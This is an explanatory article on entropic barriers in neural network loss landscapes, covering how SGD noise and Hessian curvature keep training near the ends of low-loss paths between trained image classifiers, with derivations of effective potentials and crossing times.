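# Entropic barriers in neural network loss landscapes

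## Loss landscapes, low-loss paths and noise in training

In deep learning, an entropic barrier is a passage between two solutions of a training problem that noisy training rarely crosses, even though the training loss stays low throughout. The loss rises more steeply around the passage than around the solutions at its ends, which leaves less room for low-loss networks. The idea comes from statistical physics, where a system's state at a given temperature depends on both its energy and the number of arrangements available to it. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) applied the idea to image classifiers to explain why training hardly ever follows the low-loss path that often exists between two separately trained networks.

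### Parameters, loss and noisy steps

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. An image classifier, for example, turns the pixels of an image into a probability for each class. The loss measures how badly these outputs fit the correct answers. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the examples. With ten classes, a network that gives each class the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, while one that gives the correct class a probability of 98 per cent on every image has a loss of about 0.02.

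The loss landscape is the training loss viewed as a height over the space of all parameter settings. Each point in that space is one complete network, and a network with a million parameters has a landscape over a million dimensions. A minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the loss, though researchers also use the word loosely for the place where training ends. For example, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) note in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* that the end point of their training run is not an exact critical point, meaning the slope there is not quite zero.

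Training starts from random parameters and lowers the loss step by step. The gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, points uphill, so each step goes the other way. An exact gradient would take a pass through every training example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a small random batch of examples and uses the gradient of the loss on that batch alone:

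$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta_k)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The batch gradient equals the full gradient when averaged over all the batches that could be drawn, but each batch gives a different error. For example, a batch with many cats and few lorries gives too much weight to changes that help the network classify cats. Because the batch gradient is an average over B examples, the variance of its error falls roughly as 1/B. Di Carlo and colleagues use batches of 256 in their standard set-up. Their main data set, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so one pass through the data (an epoch) takes about 196 steps and a run of 200 epochs takes about 39,000.

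The learning rate also affects the noise. If the learning rates of the steps in a stretch of training add up to a fixed amount t, the stretch contains t/η steps, and each adds a random displacement with variance proportional to η²/B. If the errors are independent, the total variance is proportional to tη/B. Doubling the learning rate therefore has about the same effect on the accumulated noise as halving the batch. This is why η/B is treated as an effective temperature, by analogy with the heat that jostles a particle in a fluid. The temperature usually drops during a run because the learning rate is lowered. Di Carlo and colleagues start at η = 0.1 and divide the rate by five at four points, which lowers the effective temperature by a factor of 625 by the end.

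The analogy has limits. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) restrict the η/B rule to small learning rates and say that it breaks down for large batches. Momentum, a common addition to SGD that carries part of each step into the next, adds another factor. Heat in a fluid jostles a particle equally in all directions, whereas SGD noise depends on the current parameter values and tends to be strongest in directions where the loss rises most steeply.

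### Stiff and soft directions

Curvature describes how fast the loss rises when the parameters move off a point. Suppose that a network has only two parameters, x and y, and that near its minimum the loss is

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(100\,x^2 + 0.01\,y^2\right)$$

For the loss L(x, y) = ½(100x² + 0.01y²), moving 0.1 from the minimum along x raises the loss by 0.5. The same increase along y takes a move of 10, a hundred times as far. The x direction is stiff and the y direction is soft, so the region of low loss is a long, narrow trough. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has eigenvalues of 100 along x and 0.01 along y. In a real network, the stiff and soft directions rarely line up with single parameters. They are combinations in which many parameters change together, and the Hessian has one eigenvalue for each direction.

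The spectrum of a trained network, meaning its full set of eigenvalues, is very lopsided. Huang and Deng summarise a decade of measurements as a few large eigenvalues well above a broad mass close to zero. Nearly all the directions open to a trained network are therefore soft. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, calls the pattern persistent and extends his explanation of it to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, and to transformers, which are used for language models.

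Kühn and Rosenow trained a three-layer network with 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10 and compared it with a linear copy, which keeps the same weights but lacks the non-linear functions between the layers. They also rescaled the inputs so that 100 directions in the data dominate. The linear copy then has only 900 directions of appreciable curvature, about 0.2 per cent of the total. In the real network, the 900 stiffest directions, apart from nine outliers, lie almost wholly outside the set that is flat in the linear copy, and the softer ones lie almost wholly inside it. Kühn and Rosenow computed the 5,000 stiffest directions one by one and inferred the rest from how much of the stiff set those 5,000 covered. The network classifies only 53 per cent of new images correctly, so the exact count should not carry over to better networks, but the concentration of curvature in a small share of directions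 does.

They attribute the many soft directions to redundancy, which a network with two parameters can illustrate. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output equals the input. For inputs of unit size, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Doubling a and halving b leaves the loss unchanged, and all pairs with ab = 1 form a curve of zero loss. The curvature along this curve is zero. The curvature across it is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, ¼), so the two points lie in the same level valley, but its sides are about eight times as steep at the second. Large linear networks have many such redundancies. The non-linear functions in real networks remove them only weakly, which turns eigenvalues of exactly zero into small ones.

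Measuring curvature takes a lot of computation. The Hessian of the 410,880-parameter network has about 169 billion entries, and for larger models researchers estimate its spectrum without writing out the matrix. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, did so for language models of up to 100 billion parameters, but most earlier work relied on small models or strong simplifications. The measurements relevant to entropic barriers come from modestly sized image classifiers.

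### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Two training runs that start from different random parameters end at different points. Researchers long pictured each point at the bottom of its own valley. This view was well supported, since the number of minima can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and the loss is high on the straight line between two trained networks. In 2016, however, Freeman and Bruna connected the minima of some simple networks by low-loss paths, although their method worked poorly on CIFAR-10.

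In 2018 two groups independently found such paths, all of them curved, for modern image classifiers. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) fixed two trained networks as the ends of a simple curve and trained its bend until the average loss along it was low. The table gives their training losses, which include a small penalty on large weights. VGG and ResNet are families of convolutional networks, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with a hundred classes.

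| Network and data | Loss at the ends | Highest loss on the straight line | Highest loss on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.20 | 0.038 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 4.94 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 |

Midway along the straight line between the two trained networks, VGG-16 misclassifies 90 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, the same error rate as random guessing among ten classes. Along the curve, the loss hardly changes. The curve doesn't have to be long or complicated. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it has a single bend and is 1.55 times as long as the straight line. It is also one of several such curves. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks found paths whose bends were 29.6 units apart, while the networks themselves were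 50 units apart.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, borrowed a method from molecular physics that relaxes a chain of networks between two minima towards low loss. They used ten minima for each type of network. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the training loss averaged 0.0162 at the minima and 0.0324 at the highest point of the paths. For a DenseNet, another convolutional design, it rose from 0.0008 to 0.0046, a nearly sixfold increase. These barriers are small only relative to the loss of an untrained network, which is 2.3. "Essentially no barriers" fits harder data less well. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the loss rose from 0.043 to 0.298, against 4.6 for an untrained network. All these peaks are upper limits, since a better search might find a lower path.

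In the toy network with the loss ½(ab − 1)², a straight line between two minima can pass through high loss even though a curve joins them at zero loss. The points (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) both have zero loss. Halfway between them on the straight line, a and b are both 2.125 and the loss is about 6.2, while the loss is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1 that joins them. Every point on that curve computes the same function, but the low-loss paths found in 2018 connect networks that compute different functions. Draxler and colleagues found that the sets of test images misclassified at two minima overlapped by at most 70 per cent in their ResNets and DenseNets. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of one end point of their low-loss curve with those of a network further along it, which helps only if the two make different mistakes. When the second network was at least about 40 per cent of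 the way along, the pair did as well as the two separately trained end points together.

This finding is now called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is one of the solutions that training finds. The connectivity is linear when the loss stays low along the straight line between two modes, which was not the case for the independently trained networks of 2018. Draxler and colleagues suggested that perhaps all the minima belong to one connected surface of low loss rather than to separate valleys. This was a conjecture based on ten minima per network, though later theorems for sufficiently large networks of certain types gave it some support. The single-valley picture, in which the low-loss solutions that training finds all lie in one connected region, comes from this conjecture.

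### A hill or a corridor between two rooms

If no loss barrier separates the minima, a noisy process should be able to drift from one to another. Garipov and colleagues hoped that sampling methods could use the paths to move between solutions, and Huang and Deng still write that the connected structure makes it easier for stochastic algorithms to explore. Di Carlo and colleagues, however, start from the observation, citing 2019 work by Marco Baity-Jesi and colleagues, that SGD settles at a well-defined minimum and rarely visits the regions in between. This raises the question of why SGD stays there when no loss barrier confines it.

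Part of the answer could be that the path is a thin curve in a space of perhaps a million dimensions, most of them soft, and nothing directs random motion along it. The effective temperature also falls with the learning rate, so a run has limited time to wander. These effects would make movement along the path slow and aimless. Di Carlo and colleagues make the stronger claim that the noise produces an average push back towards the ends of the path, because the curvature is higher in the middle.

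A ball moved about by random kicks can face two kinds of barrier between two rooms. If a hill separates the rooms, the ball has to climb it, and weak kicks seldom carry it over the top. This is an energetic barrier, a rise in the loss itself between two regions. An entropic barrier can exist even when the floor is level throughout. If the only connection between the rooms is a corridor that narrows towards its middle, few kicks send the ball into it. Once inside, the ball keeps hitting the converging walls, and on average these collisions send it back towards the wider end. This effect disappears without the kicks, whereas the hill remains.

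In a loss landscape, the walls of a low-loss path are slopes, and their curvature sets the path's width. If the curvature across the path is h, a sideways displacement x raises the loss by ½hx². A network that stays within Δ of the valley floor can therefore move at most √(2Δ/h) to either side, so quadrupling the curvature halves the width. If the curvature quadruples in ten directions at once, the available volume shrinks by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, while the loss along the floor stays the same. An entropic barrier requires side slopes that are gentle at the ends of the path and steep in the middle. The toy network has the reverse profile between its two end points, so the existence of a level path does not determine the direction of the entropic push. A plot of the loss along the path cannot show whether a pair of trained networks has an entropic barrier between them, because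 it omits the curvature across the path.

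## Theory: how curvature and noise push a model along a flat path

Two parameters are enough to describe a valley with a level floor and walls of varying steepness. Di Carlo and colleagues use the loss

$$V(x,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,x^2$$

Here y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from its floor, and g(y), which is always positive, is the curvature of the walls at y. The loss is zero everywhere on the floor (x = 0), so the gradient alone would not move a model along it. With noise, the model moves on average towards stretches where g is small.

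### One stiff and one soft direction

Suppose that x and y both follow the downhill slope and both receive random kicks ξ:

$$\dot x=-g(y)\,x+\xi_x,\qquad \dot y=-\tfrac12\,g'(y)\,x^2+\xi_y$$

The dots stand for rates of change, and g′ is the slope of g. The kicks are white noise, so each kick is independent of all earlier ones. They are equally strong in both directions, and the temperature T sets their strength. On their own, they would raise the variance of each parameter by 2T per unit of time.

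On the floor, the loss has no slope along y. Away from the floor, the slope produces a push of −½g′x² along y, which points towards smaller g. Because x² is positive on both sides of the floor, kicks to the left and right push y in the same direction, so their effects on y add up even though the kicks cancel in x.

The size of the push depends on how far the model usually is from the floor. At a fixed y, the kicks raise the average of x² by 2T per unit of time, while the walls lower it at the rate 2g⟨x²⟩. The two effects balance at ⟨x²⟩ = T/g. The balance takes a time of about 1/g to establish itself, and if y hardly moves in that time, the average can stand in for x² in the equation for y:

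$$\langle \text{force on } y\rangle=-\tfrac12\,g'(y)\,\frac{T}{g(y)}=-\frac{d}{dy}\left[\frac{T}{2}\ln g(y)\right]$$

The soft parameter y therefore moves as if its loss were the effective potential, (T/2) ln g(y). For example, if T is 0.01 and the curvature rises from 100 to 400 along the valley, the typical distance from the floor falls from 0.01 to 0.005 and the effective potential rises by 0.0069, even though the loss on the floor is zero throughout.

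The Boltzmann distribution leads to the same potential. In thermal equilibrium, the probability of finding the model at a point (x, y) is proportional to exp(−V/T). Adding up the probabilities of all x at a given y gives

$$P(y)\propto\int e^{-g(y)x^2/2T}\,dx=\sqrt{\frac{2\pi T}{g(y)}}\propto \exp\left[-\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{T}{2}\ln g(y)\right]$$

This calculation requires equilibrium, but it doesn't require x to change faster than y. Quadrupling the curvature halves both the width of the valley and the probability.

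Di Carlo and colleagues give the potential as T ln g, which is twice the correct value, because their averaged force omits the factor of one half that comes from differentiating V with respect to y. With their potential, quadrupling the curvature would cut the probability to a quarter, which contradicts the integral. The error does not affect the direction of the force, its proportionality to T or the fact that it vanishes without noise, and they use the toy model only to motivate their experiments. An earlier paper that shares an author with theirs, Wei and Schwab's *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019), includes the factor.

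The toy model also shows why the force is called entropic. The average loss at a given y is ½g⟨x²⟩ = T/2, which is the same everywhere along the valley because the model stays closer to the floor where the walls are steeper. Only the entropy S, which measures the room available to the model, changes along the valley. For a Gaussian with variance T/g, S = ½ ln(2πeT/g). The free energy, which is the average loss minus T times the entropy, is therefore (T/2) ln g plus a constant.

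### Many stiff directions

A real network has many stiff directions, and its valley floor need not be perfectly level. If L(y) is the loss on the floor and λᵢ(y) are the curvatures across it, each stiff direction contributes its own term:

$$F(y)=L(y)+\frac{T}{2}\sum_i \ln\lambda_i(y)$$

The sum covers only the stiff directions, because y already covers the soft ones. It equals the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant within the stiff directions, since that determinant is the product of their curvatures. Only relative changes matter, so a rise in curvature from 1 to 2 counts as much as one from 100 to 200. If ten curvatures quadruple, F rises by 6.9T, which matches the thousandfold loss of volume in the corridor example. Small changes also add up when there are many stiff directions. Kühn and Rosenow counted 900 in their network, and with that many, a 10 per cent rise in each curvature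 would raise F by 43T.

The model follows the downward slope of F, so it can move uphill in loss where the entropic term falls faster than the loss rises. At T = 0.001, reducing the curvature to a quarter of its value in each of ten directions lowers the entropic term by 0.0069. The noise can then carry the model up any steady rise in loss smaller than 0.0069, provided the curvature falls steadily over the same stretch. At T = 0, the entropic term disappears and the model only moves downhill in loss.

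Wei and Schwab analysed the same kind of valley with any number of stiff and soft directions. They proved that noise of equal strength in all the stiff directions lowers the determinant on average, which agrees with the formula for F. The proof assumes that the stiff directions have reached equilibrium while the soft ones are still moving, which is plausible because stiff directions reach it faster.

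The proof also assumes that the low-loss solutions near a training run form a connected valley. To check this, Wei and Schwab trained a ResNet and a VGG network on CIFAR-10. From many points along each run, they switched to full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise, until the training loss fell to about 0.005. They then measured the loss at ten points on the straight line between each solution and the next, and added intermediate solutions wherever it was too high. After the first few epochs, the loss stayed close to zero along the whole chain, which had 2,700 solutions for the ResNet and 4,020 for the VGG network, so each run moved within a valley for most of its length. Because they tested each run separately, the result doesn't establish whether separate runs share a valley.

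### Noise that follows the curvature

Unlike white noise, SGD noise tends to be strongest in the stiff directions. A small change there strongly affects the network's outputs, so the gradients of individual examples tend to be large and to differ from one another. For a cross-entropy loss, the Hessian is the sum of two parts, and one of them is proportional to the covariance of the gradient noise near a minimum. Wei and Schwab argue that the other part is small there, so that the noise covariance is approximately the Hessian divided by the batch size B. (An additional factor, for drawing batches without replacement, is 0.995 for a batch of 256 from 50,000 images.)

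This changes the balance across the valley. With time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η, the kicks now raise the average of x² by ηg/B per unit of time. The walls still lower it at the rate 2g⟨x²⟩, so that

$$\langle x^2\rangle=\frac{\eta}{2B},\qquad \langle\text{force on } y\rangle=-\frac{d}{dy}\left[\frac{\eta}{4B}\,g(y)\right]$$

The variance doesn't depend on the curvature because steeper walls pull the model back harder and the noise is stronger by the same factor. At η = 0.1 and B = 256, the typical distance from the floor is 0.014 in every stiff direction. With many stiff directions, the effective potential is η/(4B) times the sum of the curvatures, which is the trace of the Hessian.

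When the noise follows the curvature, the push still vanishes without noise and still points towards lower curvature, but the mechanism is slightly different. In the corridor picture, a narrower passage leaves the model less room. Here, the model spreads equally far from the floor everywhere, but steeper walls push it back harder. Its average loss is therefore higher where the curvature is higher, and this extra loss equals the effective potential.

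Noise that follows the Hessian also has almost no component along the valley floor, because the loss has no curvature along y when x = 0. The model therefore drifts towards the lowest trace with little random movement, whereas white noise makes it wander along the valley as it drifts. This difference affects how likely the model is to cross a stretch of high curvature.

| | White noise of temperature T | Noise that follows the Hessian |
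|---|---|---|
| Variance in a direction of curvature λ | T/λ | η/2B |
| Average extra loss in that direction | T/2 | (η/4B) λ |
| Effective potential on a level floor | (T/2) Σ ln λᵢ | (η/4B) Σ λᵢ |
| Noise along the floor | as strong as across it | almost none |

Which region counts as flatter can depend on which of the two potentials is used. Suppose that the three stiff curvatures are 100, 1 and 1 at one point on a level floor, and 50, 2 and 2 at another. Their sum falls from 102 to 54, but their product rises from 100 to 200. Noise that follows the Hessian therefore pushes the model towards the second point, while white noise pushes it towards the first. Measuring only the largest curvature is thus not enough to predict the direction of the push. If all the curvatures rise together towards the middle of a path, both kinds of noise push the model back to the ends.

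The strength of the noise is less certain than its orientation. Huang and Deng warn that the approximation linking the noise covariance to the Hessian can be poor in practice. For example, suppose a two-class classifier gives every training image a probability of 1 − δ for the correct class. The squared gradient with respect to its output score is then δ², while the curvature is δ(1 − δ). At 98 per cent confidence, the noise is about 49 times weaker than the approximation predicts. Noise and curvature still share their main directions, because both depend on how sensitive the output is to the parameters, but the push is much smaller than the formula with η/4B gives.

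### Theorems on drift along a valley

Wei and Schwab proved that, under their assumptions, the trace of the Hessian falls on average by an amount proportional to η²/B per step. Most later theorems study label noise, where a fresh random error enters the labels at every step. This case is convenient because the noise covariance equals the Hessian, up to a constant factor, everywhere on the valley floor. Huang and Deng point out that label noise differs from training on a data set with fixed wrong labels. A network can memorize fixed errors, after which its gradients vanish, whereas fresh errors keep the noise going even at zero training loss.

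For example, label noise makes the toy network with the loss ½(ab − 1)² drift along its curve of solutions to the flattest point, (1, 1), whether it starts from (4, ¼) or (¼, 4). The noise therefore drives the network away from both ends of the path between those two solutions.

A proof for general models has to separate two speeds of motion. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes the fast motion as a random walk across the valley that settles within about 1/η steps. The slow motion is a drift along the floor at a speed proportional to η² per step, so moving a fixed distance takes about 1/η² steps. Blanc and colleagues had proved in 2020 that label noise lowers the trace, but only over about η^−1.6 steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 63,000 steps at η = 0.001, while moving a fixed distance takes a million. The change they could prove is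 of order η^0.4, which goes to zero with the learning rate. In 2021, Damian and colleagues joined many such short stretches and showed that SGD reaches a near-stationary point of the loss plus a penalty.

Li and colleagues cover the full 1/η² steps and allow any noise covariance. They follow the point on the floor that the model would reach by rolling straight downhill without noise. Rolling downhill never changes this point, so following it removes the fast part of the motion and leaves an equation for the slow part. With label noise, this equation describes a drift towards a lower trace. The theorem requires the solutions to form a smooth surface with the same number of stiff directions everywhere. It also describes the limit of very small learning rates, in which the model stays within a single valley, so it supports the direction of the push but does not predict its size at the learning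 rates used in practice.

### How far the analogy with heat holds

For white noise, the free energy describes the equilibrium exactly. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also describes SGD in real networks. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps, each at a fixed learning rate and a batch size of 128. The networks' outputs did not depend on the overall size of their weights, and the researchers projected the weights back onto a unit sphere after every step so that the learning rate had the same effect throughout. For each learning rate, they recorded the average loss U and estimated the entropy S from the distances between 1,000 successive states.

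They defined the temperature as the slope of U against S, the ratio of the change in loss to the change in entropy from one learning rate to the next, rather than assuming it is proportional to η/B. This definition ensures that U − TS has its minimum at the observed state, so the test is whether a single temperature exists for each learning rate and whether it rises with the rate. Both conditions held over a broad range of learning rates in an eight-channel network, which was too small to fit all the training images. They excluded the largest rates, at which training approached a random walk, and the smallest, at which it had not yet settled.

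A network with 64 channels, which can fit all the images, behaved the same way at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates, its loss and entropy kept falling, and the temperature decayed towards zero. Sadrtdinov and colleagues explain this by the gradients of individual examples. If a network fits every example perfectly, all of these gradients vanish at the solution, and so does the noise. A smaller network cannot fit every example perfectly, so the gradients cancel on average but remain large individually. In the 64-channel network, the noise faded more slowly than the average gradient, so even this network did not fully match the ideal case. With fewer training images, the two faded at more similar rates.

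This limits the formula in which temperature is proportional to η/B. In a network that can fit its training data, a fixed learning rate does not guarantee a fixed temperature, and the entropic push weakens as the noise decreases. The experiment did not vary the batch size or use momentum, and its entropy estimate may be biased in such a high-dimensional space. The experiment is better evidence for a trade-off between loss and entropy than for any particular temperature.

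Weight decay, the small penalty on large weights, complicates the link between learning rate and temperature. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which make the output independent of the size of the preceding weights. A follow-up paper, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025), considers networks in which this holds for all weights. If the noise is equally strong in all directions along the sphere of possible weight directions, the stationary distribution is exactly a Boltzmann distribution. With ordinary SGD and weight decay, the temperature is proportional to the square root of the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. A higher learning rate also makes the weights larger, so a step of a given size changes the network less. Quadrupling the learning rate therefore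 only doubles the temperature once the size of the weights has settled.

Huang and Deng conclude that SGD generally has no thermal equilibrium, because its noise varies with direction and with the current parameters. Its distribution can stop changing while the parameters keep circulating through the landscape, as water can circulate in a basin without changing its level. The free energy then no longer determines the distribution. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker compare SGD to diffusion through a porous material. They find that, under reasonable settings, its local steady state, if one exists, is a modified Bayesian posterior. The Bayesian posterior weights each parameter setting by its fit to the data and its prior probability, and the modification accounts for how easily SGD can reach that setting. Equilibrium formulas may therefore remain useful locally, even where they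 fail for the whole landscape.

### When noise does not favour flatness

A more general version of the toy calculation shows when the push can lead to higher curvature. Along a level valley, the average force is

$$-\tfrac12\sum_i \langle x_i^2\rangle\,\frac{d\lambda_i}{dy}$$

With a single stiff direction, the force always points towards lower curvature. With several, the force weights each change in curvature by the variance of the model's fluctuations in that direction. For example, if one curvature falls from 10 to 5 along the valley while another rises from 10 to 50, and the variance is twenty times larger in the first direction throughout, the force pushes the model towards the far end, even though the total curvature rises from 20 to 55.

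Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, found such a case in networks with two linear layers. Their theory starts from the finite size of the training steps. One step of SGD ends up almost where a smooth descent on a slightly different loss would. Apart from weight decay, this entropic loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta)\rVert^2$$

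The penalty is the average squared length of the batch gradient, so training favours solutions where the gradient varies little between batches. If the noise covariance is the Hessian divided by B, the penalty on the valley floor equals η/(4B) times the trace of the Hessian, the same potential as before. If the noise is white and has constant strength, the penalty is the same everywhere on the floor and does not capture the push towards a lower determinant. The entropic loss and the free energy F are therefore different approximations, although both are called entropic.

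The solution with the lowest penalty is not always the flattest. Ziyin and colleagues derived a formula for the trace of the Hessian at that solution. One example is a network with two inputs and two outputs that has to copy its input, with random errors in the labels. If the errors are equally large on both outputs, the lowest-penalty solution is also the flattest. If the error variance is 1 on one output and 0.01 on the other, the formula gives a trace 2.3 times the minimum. Reducing the smaller variance to 0.0001 raises the trace to 18 times the minimum.

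The cause is an imbalance between the layers. A weight in the outer layer passes on only the errors of its own output, while a weight in the inner layer receives the errors of both. Training can therefore reduce total gradient noise by enlarging the outer weight of the quieter output and shrinking the corresponding inner weight. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.01, these weights become about 2.7 and 0.38, whereas both are 1 in the flattest solution. The curvature depends on the weights and inputs but not on the label errors, so the imbalance makes the loss steeper.

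In experiments with a two-layer linear network and a deeper non-linear one, Ziyin and colleagues found flatter solutions as the label noise became more balanced. They conclude that SGD has "no inherent preference for flatter minima". The calculation shows that the preference depends on the noise, but it covers linear networks with exact symmetries between their layers. Di Carlo and colleagues train image classifiers, where the noise may be distributed differently.

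SGD noise does not always push a model along a flat path. The forum post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* compares two toy landscapes, each with a line of minima leading to a flatter point. In the first, the loss has ordinary curvature across the line, and SGD zigzags along it to the flatter point. In the second, the curvature on the line is zero in both directions, so the gradient noise vanishes there and SGD gets stuck, even though no loss barrier blocks it. White noise would still push the model along a valley of this kind, because it keeps moving the model off the floor. For walls of the form ¼g(y)x⁴, the Boltzmann integral gives an effective potential of (T/4) ln g.

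Curvature can rise during training even without noise. Huang and Deng describe how full-batch gradient descent typically increases the largest curvature until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This limit is 20 at η = 0.1 and 100 at η = 0.02. Beyond it, each step along the stiffest direction overshoots the floor by more than the last. Batch noise usually keeps the curvature below the limit. Lowering the learning rate therefore both raises the limit and weakens the noise, so the loss gradient can take the network into more sharply curved regions that it could not enter before.

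Ziyin and colleagues observed both influences in a two-layer linear network with unbalanced label noise. The curvature first fell along with their gradient penalty. It then rose while the penalty kept falling, which their theory allows. In the last phase, both rose. The leading-order penalty cannot explain this last phase, and they attribute it to higher-order effects of the step size, which become important once the loss is steep.

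## Theory: why crossing an entropic barrier is unlikely but not forbidden

The effective potential of a level valley also determines how often noisy training visits each part of it. In thermal equilibrium, the density of models at a point along the valley is proportional to exp(−F/T), where F is the free energy. On a level floor, F is (T/2) Σ ln λᵢ, so the temperature cancels. Suppose that each of N stiff directions has a curvature r times higher at the narrowest point, or neck, than at the minimum. Then

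$$\frac{P(\text{neck})}{P(\text{minimum})}=r^{-N/2}$$

If the curvature doubles in a single direction, the density at the neck is 0.71 times the density at the minimum, which hardly hinders a crossing. If the curvature rises by only 10 per cent in each of 100 directions, the density at the neck falls to about 0.0085 times that at the minimum. With the same rise in 1,000 directions, the factor is about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

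Small rises in curvature in many directions make a far stronger barrier than a large rise in one, because a model in the neck has to stay slightly closer to the floor than usual in every stiff direction at once. A 10 per cent rise in curvature multiplies the probability by 0.953 for each direction, which comes to a factor of 2 × 10⁻²¹ over 1,000 directions. A model that does enter the neck can continue to the other side, since no rise in loss blocks it.

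### Temperature separates the two kinds of barrier

For an energetic barrier of height ΔL, the corresponding factor is exp(−ΔL/T). To match the neck with 1,000 directions, ΔL would have to be about 48 times the temperature. The two barriers then look the same at that temperature but respond differently to a change in it:

| Temperature | Density factor, energetic barrier | Density factor, entropic barrier |
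|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 × 10⁻⁴² | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Original | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Double | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |

Doubling the temperature makes the top of the energetic barrier about 20 billion times more accessible. The entropic barrier stays just as hard to enter, because its height in free energy also doubles.

*Entropic transport* (Burada, Schmid and Hänggi, 2009) describes the same contrast for small particles diffusing through a channel of varying width. The simulated channels are about 100 times as wide at their widest point as at their narrowest, so the entropic barrier is about 4.6 times the thermal energy at any temperature.

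More noise still makes a crossing happen sooner, but only because it speeds up all motion along the valley. Under white noise, a model takes a time of about ℓ²/2T to move a distance ℓ along a level floor. Burada and colleagues measure time in units proportional to 1/T, which makes the motion of a particle without an external force independent of temperature. In training, T is roughly proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size, and each step advances time by η. The number of steps needed is therefore proportional to B/η², whether or not the valley has a neck. Halving the batch size halves the number of steps, and doubling the learning rate cuts it to a quarter.

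The learning-rate schedule of Di Carlo and colleagues shows the difference. The first cut, after 60 of 200 epochs, divides the learning rate by five, which slows the random motion by a factor of 25 per step. By this measure, about 96 per cent of the random motion in a run happens in the first 60 epochs. The same cut has a much larger effect on an energetic barrier. If the barrier is ten times the initial temperature, its density factor drops from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻²².

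Cooling can remove an entropic barrier if the loss falls on the way into the neck, whereas it never helps a model over an energetic barrier. Suppose that the loss falls steadily by 0.01 on the way into the neck with 1,000 directions, while the entropic term rises just as steadily by 48T. The noise holds the model back until the temperature drops below about 0.0002, when the gradient pulls the model through. Burada and colleagues find an equivalent effect for particles under a constant force along the channel. Only the ratio of force to temperature matters, and when it is very large, the entropic barriers have almost no influence.

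The temperature test assumes that the valley's width varies with temperature in the same way everywhere. This holds if the loss rises quadratically across the valley at every point along the path, because every width is then proportional to √T. If the loss instead rises quartically at the ends of the path and quadratically at the neck, the width is proportional to T^¼ at the ends and T^½ at the neck. Doubling the temperature then raises the relative density at the neck by a factor of 1.19 per direction, or 5.7 for ten directions, so an entropic barrier would look partly energetic in the test.

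### How long a crossing takes

The density at the neck describes how seldom a model is there, whereas training depends on how long a model takes to get past it. For energetic barriers, physicists and chemists use Kramers' law, also called the Eyring–Kramers law. It gives the average time that a particle under weak white noise needs to leave a minimum, cross the lowest pass and reach another minimum. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews its proofs, the first complete one of which dates from 2004. In the notation used here, the law is

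$$\langle\tau\rangle\simeq\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{|\lambda_1^{\text{pass}}|\,\lambda_1^{\text{min}}}}\;\prod_{i\ge 2}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_i^{\text{pass}}}{\lambda_i^{\text{min}}}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{T}\right)$$

Here λ₁ at the pass is the only negative curvature, and the loss falls on both sides along its direction. The other curvatures are those of the walls. The exponential contains the energetic barrier and is the only factor that depends on temperature. The product contains the entropic barrier. If N wall curvatures are r times higher at the pass than at the minimum, the product is r^(N/2), the inverse of the density ratio. In Berglund's description, a broader mountain pass shortens the wait.

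Kramers' law doesn't apply to a perfectly level floor. There, the curvature along the path is zero and the formula gives an infinite time. The exact one-dimensional result from which the law follows still works, and for a level valley it becomes

$$\langle\tau\rangle=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^1\frac{dz}{W(z)}\int_0^z W(y)\,dy$$

W is the valley's combined width across all stiff directions, relative to its width at the ends, and the path runs from 0 to 1. The model starts at 0 and cannot move back past it. The double integral depends only on the shape of the valley, so T only sets the time scale.

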